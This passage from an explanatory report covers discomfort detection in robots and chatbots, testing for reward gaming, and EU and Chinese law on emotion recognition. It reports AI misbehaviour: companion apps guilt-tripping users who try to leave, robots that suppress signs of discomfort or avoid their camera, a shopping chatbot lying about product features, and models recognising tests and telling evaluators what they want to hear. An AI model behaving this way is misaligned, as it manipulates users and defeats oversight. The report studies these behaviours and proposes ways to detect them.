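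On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, followed by implying that the chatbot would suffer. The sixth app, a wellbeing service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so companies can avoid them. The audit can't show whether the other companies wanted these replies or whether their models had picked them up in training.

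The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages after an ordinary farewell, 3.6 after the bot said it had one more thing to say, and 0.93 after it tried guilt by saying it existed only for the user. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

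The "one more thing" message was the most effective and also drew the fewest complaints. Only 4% of people who carried on after it reacted negatively, compared with 33% of those who carried on after the bot pretended to grab their arm. In a separate experiment, people rated the message as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but were no more inclined to stop using the app. A company that looked only for annoyance would conclude that this tactic was harmless.

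Many people end a conversation without an explicit goodbye. In three other collections of chatbot conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 12% to 23%. A discomfort detector would let an operator also react to people who leave without saying goodbye, as soon as their replies became shorter. A home robot could similarly offer the woman a favour whenever she seemed about to switch it off, or suggest a paid upgrade when she looked tired. The one-way rule doesn't prevent this, because it covers only what the robot does with its current task. Laws against emotional manipulation may help. A designer can also send the detector's output only to the robot's stopping mechanism, so that sales software can't use it.

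### Checks for gaming

An evaluator needs several measurements because each form of suppression affects them differently. The table continues the tea example, with all figures in events per hour. A pressure pad in the woman's chair, which is not used in training, detects half of the events in which she shows discomfort. She says "stop" during one event in ten and later reports every event to a researcher.

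| | Robot's camera | Chair pad | Later reports | Explicit stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.8 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Robot causes half as much discomfort | 2.4 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Soothing talk halves the signs | 2.4 | 1.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Social pressure halves the signs and the stops | 2.4 | 1.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Robot stays out of view half the time | 2.4 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

Her later reports are the only measurement that separates real improvement from every kind of suppression. In practice they would be incomplete, but the comparison still works if she leaves out about the same share before and after training. She should give the reports in private, with the robot out of the room, and they shouldn't affect its reward, because training could then teach the robot to influence them too.

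Waiting also gives people time to discover what went wrong. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots on ratings from simulated customers. When customers rated immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their choices fell. One chatbot learned to falsely claim that televisions had a feature the customer wanted. When customers saw the likely outcome of their purchase before rating, both satisfaction and real value rose. Later reports still miss harm that people never discover, such as the false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' data.

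The chair pad can reveal that a robot is avoiding its own camera, but only if the pad's readings are not used in training. If engineers build 20 versions of the robot and keep the one that triggers the fewest pad alarms, they have started to train on those readings. They should therefore reserve at least one sensor for the final test.

An evaluator could also adapt Højmark and colleagues' method by changing whether the robot believes its detector is on. If the robot stays a metre away from the woman when it believes the detector is on but comes within 70 centimetres when it believes it is off, it is responding to the detector and not to her. The test has to be well disguised, because some language models recognised similar tests and chose the answer they thought the evaluator wanted.

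Explicit stops are easy to count, and evaluators should compare them with detected discomfort. In the example, the woman says "stop" about once for every five alarms before training, and about twice for every five after soothing talk has halved the signs of discomfort. A rise like this suggests that something is hiding her discomfort or that the detector has got worse. The comparison fails under social pressure, which reduces both the signs and the stops. An evaluator can check for pressure as De Freitas and colleagues did with goodbyes, by telling the robot to stop 200 times and noting every reply that pleads, argues or changes the subject.

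People's behaviour over the following days and weeks provides another check. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) recommends predicting several kinds of user behaviour over several periods instead of a single reaction, which makes gaming easier to diagnose. For the tea robot, these could include tonight's alarms, tomorrow's requests for tea and whether the woman still uses the robot next month. If the alarms disappear and she stops asking for tea, the robot probably hasn't made her more comfortable.

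Evaluators should examine all these figures separately for each person. If a care home's robot has learned to pressure one resident out of 50, the home's average will hardly change, but her record may show that her alarms and stops disappeared while she kept complaining to the staff.

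## Consent, privacy and the law on sensing emotion

A robot has to monitor people continuously to detect discomfort. In the earlier living-room example, more than 99% of what the robot examined showed somebody at ease. The woman in that example chose to have the robot, but her cleaner and the neighbour who visits in the evening did not. The robot can't tell whether it is bothering them without examining their faces too.

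It is hard to get people's consent before a robot senses their discomfort. By the time a robot in a hospital corridor asks a visitor for permission, its camera has already filmed him. To apply his answer on later visits, the robot would have to recognise him, which may take more sensitive data than detecting a frown. He also has no real choice about passing the robot if the corridor leads to his wife's ward.

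### What the EU bans

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the ban, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. The guidelines justify the ban mainly on the grounds that employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor, and that the scientific basis for inferring emotions is weak. On the second point, they cite the review by Barrett and colleagues.

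The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which here includes facial expressions, posture, movement, voice, heartbeat and typing rhythm. The European Commission interprets "emotion" broadly, and its examples include anxiety and boredom, so discomfort almost certainly counts. Written words are not biometric data, so the ban doesn't prohibit a chat assistant from inferring that an employee is annoyed because he wrote "fine". It does prohibit inferring this from his typing rhythm.

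The legal definition of emotion recognition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, as well as the mere detection of an obvious expression. Software may register that a worker is frowning, but it may not infer that she is unhappy. A rehabilitation robot is recognising an emotion in the legal sense if it classifies a grimace as fear, but not if it classifies the grimace as pain.

"Workplace" also has a wide meaning, which includes shops, cars and job interviews. The ban protects volunteers and self-employed people as well as employees. A call centre may track anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. In education, the Commission accepts emotion recognition in role-play, such as training for actors, if the results can't affect a student's evaluation. A mock job interview with a robot might qualify for this exception.

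The exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices, but not general monitoring for stress or burnout. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not property. An employer who relies on either needs an explicit reason, must check whether something less intrusive would work, and can't reuse the data for other purposes, such as judging performance. The Commission would allow an employer to measure workers' stress if high stress posed a specific danger, such as when they operate dangerous machines.

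### High-risk rules and the duty to inform

The Act classes all other emotion recognition as high-risk. Companies that sell high-risk systems will have to manage the systems' risks, test their accuracy and keep logs. They will also have to let the people overseeing a system interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so a company can't offer a discomfort detector in place of an explicit stop.

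These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Emotion recognition belongs to this group. For AI that is high-risk because of product-safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* adds that systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A home robot that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid most of the high-risk rules for years.

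The duty to inform people has applied since 2 August 2026, as the amendment did not delay it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an organisation using emotion recognition must tell everyone exposed to it, including children, no later than their first exposure. A hospital could put a notice at every entrance to the corridor. But a notice doesn't give anyone a choice, and the guidelines state that it doesn't make an unlawful system lawful.

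### A factory face reader, a distance sensor and a home voice detector

Suppose a factory robot watches its operator's face and slows down when he looks uneasy. If the aim is his comfort, the ban applies. The manufacturer could argue that the aim is safety, because frightened operators make dangerous mistakes. It would then have to explain why a distance sensor wouldn't be enough. The robot arm that Hostettler and colleagues tested made nearly everyone more comfortable by responding to distance alone. The 2026 amendment's definition of "safety function" also excludes functions intended solely for user assistance or convenience. That definition serves another part of the Act, but it suggests that comfort alone won't count as safety.

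A robot that reads attention or mental workload is harder to classify. The European Commission allows a university to track where students look during an online exam, but not to use emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. A factory robot that adapts to its operator's gaze could be classed as either gaze tracking or emotion recognition.

A second factory robot measures only distance and movement, and stops whenever someone comes within 88 centimetres. It doesn't infer feelings, so it isn't recognising emotions. It would be if its software interpreted a step backwards as unease. Calling the result "retreat behaviour" probably wouldn't help, since the Commission warns against avoiding the ban by relabelling emotions as attitudes. It would be safer to agree with the operator beforehand that stepping back counts as a "stop" command.

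The legal definition of emotion recognition also covers intentions. Read literally, it might include a robot that predicts from a worker's posture that he is about to reach across its path. That would be an odd result for a feature that prevents collisions, and the safety exception would probably apply. A robot that just keeps a fixed distance from workers avoids the question because it doesn't need to predict their intentions.

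The third design is a home robot that listens for tension in its owner's voice. The ban doesn't cover private life, so the company may sell the robot, subject to the high-risk rules once they apply. The company must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty to reveal emotion recognition falls on whoever uses the robot, but the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. So under this rule, nobody has to tell a visiting neighbour that the owner's robot is analysing his voice. If a care company operates the robot instead, it has to inform him.

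The home is also the cleaner's workplace. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover care robots that sometimes read the emotions of staff, as long as staff aren't the target and the operator protects them from harm. It is less clear whether the same reasoning covers a tea robot that reads a cleaner's emotions. The simplest precaution is to turn off the voice analysis while she is there.

A company could avoid most of these rules by analysing only a transcript of what people say, but this method detects frustration poorly. Michael and colleagues found that language models working from transcripts missed nearly all the frustration in one-word replies.

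### Why a safe robot can still be uncomfortable

Industrial safety standards take a different approach, because they protect people's bodies without measuring their feelings. The main international standard is ISO 10218. Its 2025 edition incorporates earlier guidance, ISO/TS 15066, on robots that share a workspace with people. One method it describes, power and force limiting, allows contact but limits how hard the robot may press or strike each part of the body. Those limits draw on tests of when pressure begins to hurt. Another, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to stay far enough away to stop before anyone reaches it. In simplified form, the distance it needs is

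distance = human speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's travel while reacting and stopping + margin for error

Suppose a robot moves at 0.4 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes 0.3 seconds to stop. The usual assumption is that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, so the person covers 0.64 metres before the robot stops, and the robot covers 0.10. With a ten-centimetre margin, the robot must keep 0.84 metres away. If better brakes cut the stopping time to 0.1 seconds, that distance falls to 0.48 metres. The robot can then work 36 centimetres closer with the same protection against collision, but the better brakes won't make anyone feel more comfortable.

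Neither method sets a limit for comfort. Under power and force limiting, a robot could brush against a worker's shoulder all day without exceeding a contact limit. EU machinery law requires manufacturers to reduce operators' discomfort and psychological stress as far as possible, but gives no figure. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most also concentrated on physical safety, while fewer dealt with standards or with social and ethical questions.

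Manufacturers could fill this gap without reading anyone's face at work. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and stopping-distance tests like those of Gao and colleagues need no emotion recognition. A manufacturer could build the results into the robot as fixed limits, but these would suit some workers badly, so each worker should be able to increase them.

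### China's proposed ethics standard

China is considering rules for the robot itself, wherever people use it. On 2 December 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a consultation on a plan to write a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots, with comments open from 3 to 9 December. The draft proposal has no legal force, and its requirements may change.

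*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a proposed Chinese standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. The robots would need a one-click switch to turn off their "emotional mode". They would have to keep indicating that they are robots, get active confirmation from the user before intimate physical contact, and not encourage emotional dependence. The standard would also require informed consent, automatic protection in private settings, encrypted storage of biometric data, deletion within set periods, and permanent erasure when the robot is scrapped.

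*China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard. It is part of a larger programme, in which the ministry proposed in August at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

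周 and 张 don't specify whether the switch would turn off the robot's displays of emotion, its sensing of the user's emotions, or both. This matters for correction because a woman who is tired of a robot's affectionate chatter may still want the robot to stop when she flinches. If one switch controls both, she has to either put up with the chatter or lose the robot's response to her flinching. Separate controls would avoid this and also let her turn off the camera while keeping the conversation.

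### Collecting less

Data minimisation, a principle of EU data protection law, means collecting only the personal data that a purpose requires. Some cues reveal far more than others about matters unrelated to discomfort.

| Cue | What the system has to capture | What else this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | The gap between the robot and the nearest person | When someone is at home and where they sit |
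| Posture and hesitation | The position of the body over time | A distinctive walk, an injury or a disability |
| Face and gaze | Video of the face | Who the person is and whom they were with |
| Pupils | Close infrared images of the eyes | The pattern of the iris, and tiredness |
| Tone of voice | Sound from the room | What everyone nearby said |
| Typed replies | Text that the assistant already has | Little that the chat doesn't already reveal |

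The cues that reveal the most about a person aren't always the most useful. In the iCub interviews, upper-body position alone was almost as accurate as all the cues together, so a designer could have left out the face with little loss of accuracy. However, the program was tested on people whose data it had been trained on, and upper-body position would still be a poor cue if it failed on strangers.

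Processing the data inside the robot reduces the risk further, because images that never reach a company's server can't leak from it. A detector that examines four seconds at a time needs to hold only four seconds of video, which it can then delete. But this doesn't change the robot's legal position, because the EU ban covers the inference itself, however briefly the robot keeps the video.

Immediate deletion also makes the detector harder to check, because without recordings nobody can find out later whether an alarm was right or whether the detector works worse for people with Parkinson's disease. A company could keep recordings only from volunteers, and counts of alarms and explicit stops for everyone else. It could still tell from those counts whether alarms had fallen while explicit stops had not.

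Deleting a recording doesn't undo what a robot has learned from it. If a robot has changed how far away it stops because of a woman's reactions, it will keep the new distance after the video is deleted. She needs a way to see and reset what the robot has learned about her, and that information shouldn't pass to the robot's next owner.

### When someone declines

A person who refuses to let a robot read her reactions should still be able to correct it. Whether she can depends on how the software treats missing data. In the earlier example, the robot that went ahead unless the woman looked uneasy took a bad action 12% of the time. If she turned off the camera and the software took the lack of an alarm to mean she was calm, the robot would always go ahead, and the figure would rise to 40%.

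Under the one-way rule, a robot without its camera would ask every time. Bad actions would rise from 2% to 8%, a much smaller loss. The robot could offset some of this loss by moving more slowly and keeping a larger fixed distance, so that perhaps one person in twenty, instead of one in five, would have stopped it before it got that close.

Shared rooms are more difficult, because a camera filming a resident who has agreed will also film the one beside her who hasn't. A care home could limit face and voice sensing to the private rooms of residents who want it, and in the lounge rely on residents' distance from the robot. Another option is a wearable sensor, such as the neckband that Parreira and colleagues tested. It films its wearer's face from below, so it should capture much less of other people than a camera on the robot would.

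Even the spoken command "stop" requires an always-on microphone. The robot can recognise that one word without storing or transmitting any sound, but some people will reasonably object to the microphone. They need a physical stop button within reach, and the robot shouldn't come close to them unless they have one.
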